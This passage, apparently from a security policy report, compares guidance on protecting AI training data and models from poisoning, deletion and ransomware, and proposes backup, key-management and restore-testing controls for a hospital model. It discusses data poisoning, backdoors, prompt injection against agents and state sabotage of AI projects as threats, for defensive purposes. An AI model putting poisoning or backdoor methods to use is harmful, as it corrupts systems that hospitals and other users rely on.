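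The newest of these is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. Its two examples are a model that predicts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applicants (NIST, 2026). NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by the end of June 2026, but the project page's updates, which run to October, do not mention one.

The outline works through 11 controls as examples and proposes another 48. They include provenance, input validation, denial-of-service protection, and checks on the integrity of software and information. None comes from the catalogue's contingency-planning family, which covers backups, alternative storage sites and recovery.

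NIST assumes that an organisation has already adopted its baseline for systems of moderate importance, which includes contingency planning. The overlay adds only what AI requires beyond that baseline, so it does not imply that NIST considers backups unnecessary. NIST also states that its list of controls is incomplete.

That explanation accounts for only part of the omission, because NIST does repeat some baseline controls to adapt them to AI. For example, the outline extends the requirement to record a system's approved configuration to machine-learning libraries, model settings and data pipelines, which an ordinary IT department might overlook. Backups could benefit from the same treatment. A hospital might back up its servers every night but leave out the checkpoints because they are large, or the label file because it is on a researcher's computer.

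The outline does cover some threats to availability. Its physical controls include automatic voltage regulation and alarms for environmental problems such as overheating. It also has a control for detecting denial of service, although the accompanying note first discusses data that could corrupt the model. The note then warns of a "self-inflicted" outage, in which a model overloads its own system by updating itself without limit.

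### European rules and other references

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will be binding, unlike the American guidance. It covers high-risk AI systems, which would probably include the hospital's model if the hospital were in the EU. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. The Article is looser about backups. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, so a provider could plausibly comply with a standby system that kept the service running, without a second copy of its training data.

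ETSI, a European standards body, is more direct in its baseline standard for AI security. It requires operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems, and adds that they should be able to restore a known good state. The standard does not specify which stored items make up that state.

In December 2025, American, Australian and other agencies published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and power grids. The principles call for human oversight and for failsafes in case the AI goes wrong. These measures protect whatever depends on the model and would matter equally whether data was corrupted or destroyed, but they do not restore the model.

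MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI rather than a set of requirements. It lists both training-data poisoning and denial of AI service. The general technique of encrypting files for ransom is in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, so a security team that planned only from ATLAS could miss an attack that would make its models' weights unreadable.

### The documents compared

| Document | Corruption | Destruction | Service denial |
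|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, 2025 sheet | Main subject, with detailed advice on provenance, hashes, signatures and filtering | No advice on backup or recovery, though access controls could prevent some deletions | No specific advice |
| NSA and partners, 2024 guidance | Hashes, signatures, testing and checks on suppliers | Immutable backups, archived copies of each release, and rollback, with little detail | Monitoring for repetitive inputs and a way to cut connections |
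| Megas and colleagues, draft profile | High priority for data inventory and provenance | Moderate priority for tested backups, which are meant for recovery from poisoning or compromise | Moderate priority for adequate computing capacity |
| NIST, overlay outline | Integrity checks, provenance and input validation | No contingency-planning controls listed, because the outline assumes a general baseline | Controls for preventing and detecting denial of service |
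| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate | Backup plans as one optional form of redundancy | A general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's performance |

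## Why does the guidance put integrity first?

The agencies give reasons for protecting data from corruption, but they do not argue that destruction matters less. The NSA and its partners explain why data need protecting and which protections they assume are already in place, and NIST explains what its taxonomy leaves out. Banerjee and Aarne add an economic argument. The other likely reasons are inferences from how organisations use AI and how attackers behave.

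### Data determine what a model does

The main reason the NSA and its partners give is that models learn their "decision logic" from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. An attacker normally has to change an ordinary program's code to change what it does, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag such a change. Poisoning the data leaves the code unchanged, and the false rule the model learns is spread across its weights, where nobody can simply read it.

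The agencies therefore want organisations to ensure that nobody has tampered with their data and that the data contain nothing malicious or unauthorised and no accidental duplicates or anomalies. They warn that neglect can lead to corrupted data, compromised models, leaks and non-compliance, but do not list data loss among the consequences.

This is a good reason to put integrity first once a model is in use, because deleting its training archive would not change its answers.

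But the same premise is an argument for backups, since the more a system's behaviour depends on data, the more its owner loses when the data disappear. A programmer who loses the code of an ordinary program can rewrite it from a description of what it should do. Nobody can do that for the hospital's model, because its rules for recognising a collapsed lung exist only in the weights, and the hospital needs the X-rays and labels to produce them again.

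Deleting part of the training data can change what the next model learns. If an attacker deletes most of the X-rays from portable machines, the hospital would need the missing images back to correct the model. A defender of the agencies could argue that deletion only delays the next model, whereas poisoning makes it wrong, but that describes an attack that deletes everything.

### Leaving the basics to other documents

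The NSA and its partners also assume that AI data security depends on "robust, fundamental cybersecurity protection for all datasets" used to build and run AI systems, and they refer readers to SP 800-53 for general good practice. That catalogue covers backups, so the agencies could reasonably leave backups out of a document about what is specific to AI.

However, the agencies kept encryption, access controls, certified storage devices and the secure erasure of old drives, which are also ordinary security measures. A hospital would erase a drive the same way whether it held X-rays or payroll records. The assumption explains how the agencies could omit backups, but not why they omitted backups and kept drive erasure. The basics they kept mostly protect secrecy or integrity, which suggests that they had already settled on those two concerns when they chose what to repeat.

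General controls also protect only the assets someone has listed. A hospital that wrote its backup plan before it had any models may never have added the radiologists' labels to it. The agencies' phrase "all datasets" doesn't help much, because a reader could take it to exclude weights and checkpoints.

Arguably, the hospital's inventory is at fault, and repeating general advice in every specialised document would make them all longer without making anyone more likely to follow it. NIST's draft profile does give data inventories its highest priority. But the agencies could have dealt with the problem in one sentence by naming the AI assets that a general backup plan should include.

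### What NIST left out

NIST had a different reason, the scope of its subject. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning, and leave more conventional ones to other taxonomies. They also exclude failures that happen without an attacker, such as inaccuracy caused by a design flaw.

A narrower scope kept the work manageable. Researchers posted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, and the taxonomy does not attempt to cover them all. Vassilev and colleagues also do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. Their omission of deleted training sets is therefore not evidence of how likely or how serious such a deletion would be.

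The boundary is not entirely clear. The taxonomy includes altering the source code of a learning algorithm, or of a software library it uses, which looks much like a conventional attack. It is presumably included because the altered code makes the model learn the wrong thing. By contrast, an attacker can delete a training set without exploiting anything about how models learn.

Dividing the work this way is sensible as long as defenders use both kinds of catalogue. A team that relied only on NIST's taxonomy might assume that the entries under "availability" were complete. If it also used MITRE's ATT&CK, it would find ransomware listed there, but would still have to work out which AI files were hardest to replace.

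### Do markets already protect availability?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that availability needs less help from government because customers already demand it. Outages cost a company revenue and damage its relationships with customers. They add that confidentiality is getting more attention, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft. Nothing comparable exists for integrity, so they ask the government to fund research and write voluntary standards.

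They concede that companies have similar reputational reasons to prevent integrity failures. If a scandal over a backdoored model would also drive customers away, it isn't obvious why market incentives would favour availability over integrity.

One likely explanation is that customers notice an outage immediately but cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. A developer that spends heavily on checking its data therefore has little to show them for it. The two failures also harm different people. A developer that loses its weights has to pay to retrain the model, but if it releases a backdoored model, much of the harm falls on its customers and their customers. This makes the market argument stronger than Banerjee and Aarne's version.

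The weakness in this argument is that it applies only to uptime. Revenue gives a company a much stronger reason to keep its service running than to protect the files behind it. The ratings below are rough judgements about a company that sells access to its own model.

| Asset | When users would notice its loss | Commercial reason to keep a spare copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | Usually within hours | Strong, because the service may stop |
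| Latest checkpoint of a long training run | Only if the next version is late | Strong, because the company would have to pay for the computation again |
| Training data and labels | When the company cannot update the model | Moderate, but easy to postpone |
| Older checkpoints | Almost never | Weak |
| Provenance records | Almost never | Weak, unless a customer or regulator asks for them |

A company has a strong incentive to protect the latest checkpoint of a training run costing millions, whether or not customers can see it. It has less incentive to protect an old checkpoint, which costs money to store every month and is useful only if something goes wrong. But if the company discovers that someone poisoned its data three months ago, an old checkpoint may be the only clean one it has. Market incentives therefore do the least to protect some of the copies a company would need to recover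 from an integrity attack.

The argument also applies poorly to organisations that do not sell AI. A hospital whose model fails loses some of its radiologists' time but may lose no income.

### Schneier's case for integrity

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School, goes further than the agencies. In *The Age of Integrity* (2025), he tells anyone building an AI system that integrity is "your biggest security problem".

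Schneier argues partly from history. The internet's designers in the 1960s had to build a network that stayed available when parts of it failed. Later, engineers had to keep information confidential on a network where breaches happen. Schneier thinks the next task is to keep data and computation correct when some of the network is corrupt, though he doesn't assume this is possible.

The other part concerns AI agents. Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, borrow a model of decision-making developed for fighter pilots, in which a pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. An AI agent goes through the same loop, but an attacker may have written the web page that it observes, or poisoned the data from which it learned to interpret that page. Ignoring untrusted sources would make the agent much less useful, and checking every source would slow it down. Raghavan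 and Schneier conclude that a designer can choose only two of fast, smart and secure.

They also point out that an attacker can poison training data and wait years before using the result. This is a good reason to worry about stored data, but their claim that fine-tuning preserves backdoors is too strong. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, fine-tuning removed most of an ordinary backdoor.

Many of Schneier's other examples involve the input a model receives while it is running. *The Age of Integrity* mentions prompt injection and stickers that make a self-driving car misread a road sign. These attacks are serious, but they leave the training archive untouched, so the examples don't help a hospital decide whether to spend its next £10,000 on checking its X-rays or on copying them.

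Schneier's definition of integrity is also much wider than the one the agencies use. It covers removing an allergy from a patient's notes, and it treats a computer's undo button and its ability to restart as integrity measures. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, which he co-wrote, adds the prevention of accidental data loss. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows machines around the world, and flights were cancelled. Most of the affected passengers would probably have called this an availability failure, but according to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), Schneier told a security conference that it was "definitely an integrity failure".

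Schneier claims that most attacks on AI systems are attacks on integrity, but he gives no count, and the claim is easy to make with a definition this wide. Under the same definition, a backup that restores a deleted archive is also an integrity measure. His argument is therefore a poor defence of guidance that recommends hashes and signatures but leaves out backups. He himself lists recovery from an integrity breach among the problems that researchers still need to solve.

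Schneier also has a professional interest in the subject. He works with Inrupt, which develops software based on Solid, a system for giving people control of their own data. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* recommends Solid as one of the protocols that could help. His connection to Inrupt is no reason to dismiss his argument.

### Copying data is easier than judging them

Raghavan and Schneier offer a more useful explanation for the agencies' priorities. Engineers addressed availability failures by replicating data and spreading systems across many places, and confidentiality breaches by using encryption that also detects tampering. Integrity has no similarly mature technique for keeping a system working correctly when some of its data are false.

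If the agencies reasoned in the same way, they had good reason to give integrity more pages. An IT department can copy 100,000 X-rays without any medical knowledge, but it cannot tell whether the labels are right. Signatures and provenance records are only a partial help. The NSA and its partners quote a warning that provenance metadata alone cannot show whether content is "true".

However, a mature technique may still go unused. Replication also mainly addressed accidental failures, such as a broken disk, where another disk has the same files. If an intruder with an administrator's password deletes a file, a replicated system may promptly delete it from every disk. Protecting a copy from someone with valid credentials takes separate precautions, and the agencies could not assume that every reader had taken them.

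### Poisoning without breaking in

The guidance probably also puts integrity first because ordinary security does not stop an outsider from publishing poisoned material on the web and waiting for a developer to collect it. Specialised guidance reasonably concentrates on attacks that the usual defences would miss.

This explains the agencies' detailed advice on the data supply chain well, but it doesn't explain all ten of their general practices. For example, checking a stored file's hash protects against someone who gains access to the file after the organisation has collected it, and that person could often delete the file instead of altering it.

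Outsiders can also make data unavailable without breaking in, for example by withdrawing a dataset. This is usually less dangerous than poisoning because the developer can see that the data is missing. But someone who reads only about attackers may not think to copy a dataset while it is still online.

### A large literature on one kind of attack

The agencies had plenty of research on poisoning to draw on. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that was learning to recognise computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Their figure of 11,354 papers covers all of adversarial machine learning, including attacks that trick a finished model or extract private data from it, so the number on poisoning can't be determined from it.

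The number of papers on poisoning mostly reflects what interests researchers, so it does not show that attackers prefer poisoning. A new way to plant a backdoor can make a publishable paper, but the effect of deleting a file is too obvious to publish.

Still, the research gives a legitimate reason for the emphasis. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that some cryptography has. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Readers need more explanation of integrity threats, which have partial, changing solutions, than of availability threats, which they can largely solve by making a protected copy.

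### Readers who act on the answers

The agencies may also have put integrity first because their readers include defence contractors, federal bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, for whom a wrong answer can be worse than no answer. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of intelligence analysts whose AI system consistently underestimates an adversary.

These organisations do use AI a great deal. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used it daily or several times a week, although in their summary they misstate this as more than 60% using it daily. They also report that the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

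Heavier use also makes losing a system more harmful. A hospital that has used its model for a month can easily go back to the old routine. After ten years, it may have fewer radiologists, and some may never have worked without the model. The difference in harm between a wrong answer and no answer is therefore likely to shrink as organisations come to depend on AI.

Many of these readers also buy their models from someone else, so they never hold the training data or checkpoints. This could explain why the agencies did not discuss backing those up, but only partly, because the same document gives advice on collecting data and training models.

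### Few attacks, or few reports?

Officials may have neglected destruction because they knew of hardly any cases involving AI assets. ENCFORGE, the ransomware that looks for model files, became public in 2026, after the joint sheet came out. The campaign against Amazon's storage customers became public a few months before the sheet, but the published accounts did not mention models or training data.

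Confirmed poisoning attacks are also very scarce, which weakens this explanation. Known incidents alone would have given the agencies little reason to write about either threat. However, researchers had demonstrated poisoning. Carlini and colleagues could show on their own copy of a dataset that a cheap attack worked, and the agencies could then recommend specific countermeasures.

Reporting may also be incomplete for both types of attack, so the small number of known cases does not establish which is more common.

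Attackers' motives provide some indirect evidence. Banerjee and Aarne do not consider criminal groups leading suspects for integrity attacks, because corrupting a model pays badly compared with stealing it or using ransomware. They describe how an attacker could make money by buying shares and then biasing the models that investment funds rely on to favour them. But the attacker could not be sure how much the models would influence trading, and regulators might notice the purchases.

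Banerjee and Aarne narrow down who might attack integrity by arguing that criminals who want money are more likely to lock up an organisation's models than to corrupt them. An ordinary hospital probably has more to fear from extortionists than from foreign intelligence services, so if they are right, it has reason to give destruction more attention than the joint sheet does.

### Would states destroy each other's AI projects?

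For the largest AI developers, the most serious threat may come from governments. In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that states might sabotage their rivals' AI projects. Their argument concerns superintelligence, which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly all cognitive tasks.

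Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, break the argument into four steps, using the United States and China as the example:

1. The first country to build superintelligence could gain a military lead that no rival could overcome.
2. China would rather risk a war than let the United States dominate it, so it would threaten to sabotage American projects that came too close.
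3. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight that war.
4. Both countries would therefore hold back, and the result would be stable.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The methods they describe range from covertly degrading a training run to physically damaging a data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar series of escalating steps, including cyberattacks, model poisoning and, among the more extreme, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

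A state could thus sabotage a rival by corrupting data or destroying it. It might prefer corruption if it wanted to slow the rival quietly, since the developer could mistake the damage for a failed experiment. If the sabotage were meant as a warning, the rival would need to notice it.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this would work like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and no single advance clearly calls for a response. A country might conceal its progress, and the victim of a cyberattack might not know whom to blame. The attack could also provoke a much worse conflict. They note that a 2018 US policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

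In a reply posted under their essay, a defender of the theory suggests drawing a clearer line at the use of thousands of AI systems to automate AI research completely. The defender argues that this would probably take months, giving rivals time to detect and disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) counters that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the theory's proponents admit.

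These objections mainly concern whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace. They give less reason to doubt that a government might try sabotage anyway. Wildeford and Delaney do argue that an attack might achieve little, because the victim could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. But this depends on good backups, since the developer could resume training quickly only if it had a recent checkpoint and the training data at another site.

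Analysts also disagree about whether stronger protection would make the world safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if leading projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take the opposite view and want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience, combined with mutual restraint. This dispute is about the few projects that might produce superintelligence, and nobody is arguing against protecting ordinary data such as a hospital's X-rays.

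Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage unlikely at AI's current level of ability. By "sabotage" they mean only poisoning a model so that it performs worse. They see no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI, and do not think AI is yet essential to weapons development. They note that past state sabotage has targeted military technology or critical infrastructure. One example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. Their view is not wholly independent of the criticism above, since Aarne reviewed Wildeford and Delaney's essay before publication.

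Their report does not cover bugs that secretly slow a rival's training runs, but they call such attacks on training infrastructure "quite plausible", especially during an intense arms race. They do not estimate how likely a state is to delete a developer's weights or bomb its data centre.

Their reasons for doubting sabotage by poisoning would apply to those attacks too. If a rival's AI is not yet important enough to justify secretly poisoning it, an open attack that invites retaliation is hardly worthwhile. But Banerjee and Aarne think AI could soon become central to weapons, and they expect states to attempt sabotage if it does.

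## What controls would protect AI assets against destruction?

Most of the necessary controls predate today's AI systems. They are in the contingency-planning family of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). NIST wrote them for any computer system, so a hospital has to work out how to apply them to X-rays, labels and model weights.

Few organisations have to adopt the whole family. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, lists the controls that each class of service must meet. FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning (CP)* covers 49 controls and enhancements, which are additions that make a control stricter. These are the most relevant to destroyed AI assets:

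| Control | What it requires | FedRAMP classes that must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| CP-9 | Back up data, software and documentation | B, C and D |
| CP-2(8) | Identify critical assets | C and D |
| CP-6(1) | Keep the backup site far enough away to avoid the same threats | C and D |
| CP-9(1) | Test that backups are readable and intact | C and D |
| CP-9(2) | Restore a sample of the backups as part of a test | D |
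| CP-9(3) | Store copies of critical software and security information separately | D |
| CP-2(7) | Coordinate plans with outside providers | None |
| CP-4(4) | Rehearse a full recovery | None |
| CP-9(7) | Require two people to delete a backup | None |

A cloud provider could therefore meet Class D, which has the longest list, even if it never rehearsed a full recovery and a single administrator could delete every backup.

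*Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), a NIST profile that replaced a 2022 version this June, applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to ransomware. The draft AI profile builds on the same framework, so a hospital that already has a ransomware plan could add its AI assets to that plan instead of writing a new one.

### Recovery objectives for each asset

Under CP-2, an organisation writes a plan that sets recovery objectives and restoration priorities. The hospital should list actual files and their locations, because "the model" might mean a folder on the reading-room server, a copy in the cloud and a settings file on somebody's laptop. NIST also counts people and manual procedures among the critical assets. If only one researcher knows how to convert the scanner's files into the format the model reads, the hospital needs written instructions for doing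 so.

The settings are easy to overlook. Megas and colleagues want organisations to track an AI system's configuration as carefully as its software. Suppose the hospital's model flags an X-ray when its estimated chance of a collapsed lung is above 30%. If the hospital restores the right weights but the threshold returns to a default of 50%, the model will miss some of the patients it used to catch.

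The hospital might choose objectives like these:

| Asset | Most recent work it accepts losing | Longest wait until the asset is usable |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption keys | None | 15 minutes |
| Approved weights and settings | None | 1 hour |
| Test set | None | 1 day |
| Retrieval index and its documents | 1 day | 1 day |
| Checkpoints from a current training run | 6 hours | 1 day |
| Provenance records and change logs | 1 hour | 1 week |
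| Labels | 1 day | 1 week |
| X-rays for training | 1 day | 1 month |

The hospital restores the keys first because it cannot open the encrypted weights without them. It can easily avoid losing work on the weights, because approved weights don't change and a copy made before release stays current until the next version. Labels change whenever a radiologist works on them, so a morning copy is out of date by the afternoon. The logs also need frequent copying, because the last hour of entries may be the only record of what an intruder did.

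### Copies that one password cannot delete

Storing a backup at a distant site protects it from fire and flood, but an intruder with the right password can still delete it remotely. In its note on CP-6(1), NIST calls the separation between sites "less relevant" to hostile attacks. NIST also lists a mirrored system at a second site as a way to back up data, but that system may copy the intruder's deletions.

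The hospital therefore needs a separate account for its backups, with different passwords and preferably different administrators. It is safer for the backup system to log in to the reading-room server and copy its files, with permission only to read, than for the server to send them. If the server sends the files, it must hold a credential for the backup account, and an intruder on the server might be able to use that credential to delete the backups.

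At least one copy should also be immutable, as the NSA and its partners recommend. Some products let a privileged user lift the lock early. The hospital should find out who has that power, and what happens to locked files if somebody closes the account or stops paying.

Tarleton State University in Texas has applied this idea to CP-9(3). For sensitive or high-impact information, Tarleton State University's *CP-9(3): Separate Storage for Critical Information* calls for immutable storage, backups that its production networks cannot reach directly, or both. A hospital with irreplaceable X-rays should probably have both, because different events destroy different copies. Suppose it keeps its working files in a cloud account:

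| Copy | Someone steals the account's administrator password | Fire destroys the provider's data centre | The provider closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror in another region, same account | Lost | Survives | Lost |
| Immutable copy in a separate account, same data centre | Survives | Lost | Survives |
| Disconnected drive at the hospital | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The disconnected drive looks best in the table, but its backup is only as recent as the last time somebody plugged it in. Drives also fail, and people forget to update them. A disconnected drive suits approved weights, which change a few times a year, better than labels, which change every day.

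### Spare keys

The hospital also has to back up its keys separately from the data. NIST includes key-management systems in the critical software that CP-9(3) covers. But Tarleton lists that control under NIST's high baseline, and NIST's draft overlay for AI assumes only the moderate baseline. An organisation could meet that baseline without any specific requirement to keep a separate copy of its keys.

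Circular dependencies are a common danger. The hospital might encrypt the backup of its key vault and store the password in that vault, or require staff to log in through a server that they cannot restore without the key. Either arrangement works until an attack destroys the vault or the server. A printed recovery code in a safe avoids the problem, provided staff know which safe holds it.

A copy of the key can also be stolen. Secret sharing reduces this risk by dividing a key among, say, five people so that any three of them can rebuild it. In simplified form, the key is the point where a curve y = a + bx + cx² crosses the vertical axis, and each person holds a different point on the curve. Any three of these points determine the curve and therefore the key. Two points don't narrow down the key, because curves through them can cross the axis anywhere. The hospital can therefore recover the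 key even if two of the five points are lost, while a thief would have to steal three.

The hospital must also keep retired keys for as long as any backup depends on them. If it changes its key every January and keeps backups for three years, an administrator who deletes old keys while tidying the vault could make years of X-rays unreadable.

### Slowing deletion down

Organisations have to delete some data, if only to make room for more, but it is dangerous for one person or program to be able to delete a great deal of it immediately. CP-9(7) requires two people to act together to delete a backup. NIST wants both to know enough to judge whether the deletion is proper, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely.

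Delaying permanent deletion helps when both people make the same mistake. The storage system can hide a deleted file but keep it for another 14 days. This gives the hospital time to notice the mistake, provided that the person who deleted the file cannot also empty the hidden store. An alert for unusually large deletions makes noticing more likely, but staff will learn to ignore it if it also fires every time someone clears a temporary folder.

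AI agents need tighter limits because an agent can issue thousands of commands before anyone reads the first alert. Megas and colleagues recommend giving agents the least access their work requires. They say that in most applications, an organisation should restrict or forbid an agent's ability to run arbitrary code, confine it to an isolated environment, or require approval and monitoring. For incidents in AI-based cyber defence, they also want a way to remove a compromised agent's privileges quickly.

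Suppose a developer uses an agent to clear old checkpoints. The agent could propose a list of files without having permission to delete any of them, and an ordinary program would check the list against fixed rules. The program might block deletion of approved weights or the three newest checkpoints, and reject any list longer than 20 files. Files that passed would go into the hidden store for 14 days, so they could be recovered if the agent had misjudged which ones were old.

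The agent should have no credentials for the backups, and an organisation should not count it as one of the two approvers under CP-9(7). NIST specifies two qualified individuals, and two agents running the same model might well make the same error.

A human approver who sees 50 correct lists in a row may approve the 51st without reading it. Fixed rules don't depend on anyone's attention, so they should cover the worst cases, leaving people to judge the rest.

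### Datasets and models from outside

A developer can protect itself against the withdrawal of a dataset by keeping its own copy from the day it first uses the data. The copy should include the licence, a hash of each file, and the software that reads the data. For a dataset such as LAION-400M, it should include the images, not just links to them.

Downloaded models need the same care. The weights usually come with a settings file and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units the model reads. With the wrong tokenizer, the model would receive different units from those it was trained on, and its output could be nonsense even if every weight was correct.

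Customers who reach a model only through a provider's service cannot copy it. In CP-2(7), NIST asks organisations to coordinate their contingency plans with those of outside providers, and it acknowledges that depending on providers can make planning harder. For an AI service, coordination might mean a contract that guarantees six months' notice before the provider retires a model. The customer can also keep its prompts and test cases, and try them on a second provider's model before it needs to switch. A contract with a second provider is not enough on its own, because prompts written for one model often work less well on another.

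### Testing a restored model

A backup program may report success every night and still leave the hospital with unusable files. CP-9(1) therefore requires testing that backups are readable and intact. NIST gives the example of decrypting a random sample of files from the backup site and comparing them with the originals. CP-9(2) also requires restoring some of the system's functions from a sample of the backups.

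Comparing files is enough for X-rays. A model also has to run and give the right answers, so its restore test needs several checks, each of which finds different faults:

| Check | Fault it can find |
|---|---|
| Compare the file's hash with one stored elsewhere | A damaged, incomplete or substituted file |
| Load the weights with the restored software | A missing key, settings file or software library |
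| Run fixed inputs and compare the results with stored answers | The wrong settings, threshold or image conversion |
| For a checkpoint, resume training briefly | Missing training state or data |

The hash has to come from somewhere the attacker cannot edit. If it is stored beside the weights, anyone who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

The fixed inputs catch errors that the other checks miss. If a software update reverses the brightness of every X-ray before the image reaches the model, the hash will still match and the weights will still load, but the model's answers could be worthless. The hospital should therefore store a few hundred X-rays, including enough from portable machines, with the exact scores that the approved model gave them.

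A smaller test is more likely to miss a rare fault. If a fault changes the result for one X-ray in 100, a random test of 200 images has about a 13% chance of missing it (0.99^200). With 500 images, the chance is below 1%.

A restored model's scores may not match the old ones to the last decimal place, because different processors round numbers slightly differently. The hospital could accept a difference of up to 0.001 as long as no X-ray moves across the threshold for flagging. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it, so comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a fixed text is better than comparing two freely written answers.

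To test a checkpoint, a developer briefly restarts training from it and compares the model's error with the log from the original run. This requires more than the weights and the optimiser's running figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta doubled the batch size (the amount of text used for each weight adjustment) twice during the largest model's main training run and changed the mix of data several times. A developer who restored a checkpoint from such a run would need to know which settings applied at that point and which data the model had already seen.

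None of these checks can show that the model was free of backdoors when the hospital saved it.

### Working without the model

Recovery takes time, and people need a way to work until it is finished. NIST suggests that plans cover orderly reductions in service and a return to manual procedures. At the hospital, a manual procedure only has to replace the model's sorting of the queue. Referring doctors could mark urgent cases, and a radiologist could look quickly through all new X-rays once an hour.

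The hospital has to plan for the staff time this takes. If 100 X-rays arrive each day and each quick look takes 20 seconds, the extra work is about 33 minutes a day. The interruptions may be a greater burden than the added time. A system that makes decisions without human checks would need a much larger reserve of trained people.

The hospital could also keep its previous approved model as a fallback, on a separate machine with a separate password. It should test this model in advance and tell the radiologists what the model does badly. The fallback works well after a deletion, but it is little use against poisoning if it was trained on the same corrupted data.

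Restored weights also need a computer to run on. Under CP-7, an organisation arranges a second processing site and makes sure the equipment is either there or covered by a contract to supply it in time. A large model needs processors with a lot of memory, whereas ordinary office software runs on almost any server. After a fire at a big data centre, hundreds of customers could need the same processors on the same day. An enhancement to CP-7 calls for agreements that give the organisation priority, and FedRAMP requires this enhancement in Classes C and D.

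When an organisation restores a model from backup, it should tell staff which version they are using. Megas and colleagues recommend this for cyber defence, along with telling people how long it will be before automated functions return. The advice also applies elsewhere. For example, a radiologist who doesn't know that the hospital has switched to last year's model could trust it too much.

### Rehearsals

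Rehearsals range from a tabletop discussion to rebuilding the whole system. NIST lists a ransomware attack that encrypts data on servers among the events an organisation might simulate in training. CP-4(4), the full recovery that no FedRAMP class requires, is the most expensive kind of rehearsal and the most informative.

The hospital could start by assuming that an intruder has deleted everything its main administrator account can reach. Staff would then work in an isolated copy of the network, using only what that account could not reach. They would recover the keys, load the weights, run the fixed X-rays through the model and rebuild the retrieval index, recording how long each step takes. If the plan allows an hour for the weights and the team needs four, the hospital must either change its arrangements or revise the objective to four hours.

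NIST also describes deliberately breaking parts of a system, because this can reveal unexpected dependencies. For example, the recovery instructions might be on the server that the exercise treats as destroyed, or the only person with access to the backup account might be on holiday. CP-2 requires organisations to distribute the contingency plan to key people, and the hospital should keep at least one copy on paper.

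A rehearsal held on a weekday morning with plenty of warning is still easier than a real attack. Once staff can complete this basic version, the hospital could hold a rehearsal without notice or exclude the engineer who designed the backups.

### Storage for a 70-billion-parameter model

The storage needed to back up a model depends on whether the developer wants to run it again or resume training it. A finished language model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, is a 140-gigabyte file.

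A checkpoint that can resume training is much larger. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model with AdamW, a common optimiser, and used similar recipes for the smaller ones. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent adjustment signals and one of their squares. Training programs often store these averages, and a more precise copy of each weight, as 32-bit numbers of 4 bytes each. In those formats, a checkpoint needs 14 bytes per parameter. The prices below assume $23 per terabyte a month, roughly what standard cloud storage costs.

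| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | $3.22 |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB | $6.44 |
| Running average of the adjustment signals | 4 | 280 GB | $6.44 |
| Running average of their squares | 4 | 280 GB | $6.44 |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB | $22.54 |

A developer short of space could leave out the 16-bit weights, because rounding the 32-bit copy recreates them. Archive storage is cheaper but can take hours to return a file. Providers may also charge for moving data out, in which case frequent restore tests cost more than the table shows.

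These sums are small compared with the cost of training. Training this model would cost about $1.2 million, using the same assumptions as for the earlier 13-billion-parameter model, including $3 an hour for each processor. Storing three separate copies of the finished weights would cost less than $10 a month. Cost is therefore a poor reason for having no spare copy of a finished model, although it is a reasonable argument against keeping every checkpoint.

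### How often to save a checkpoint

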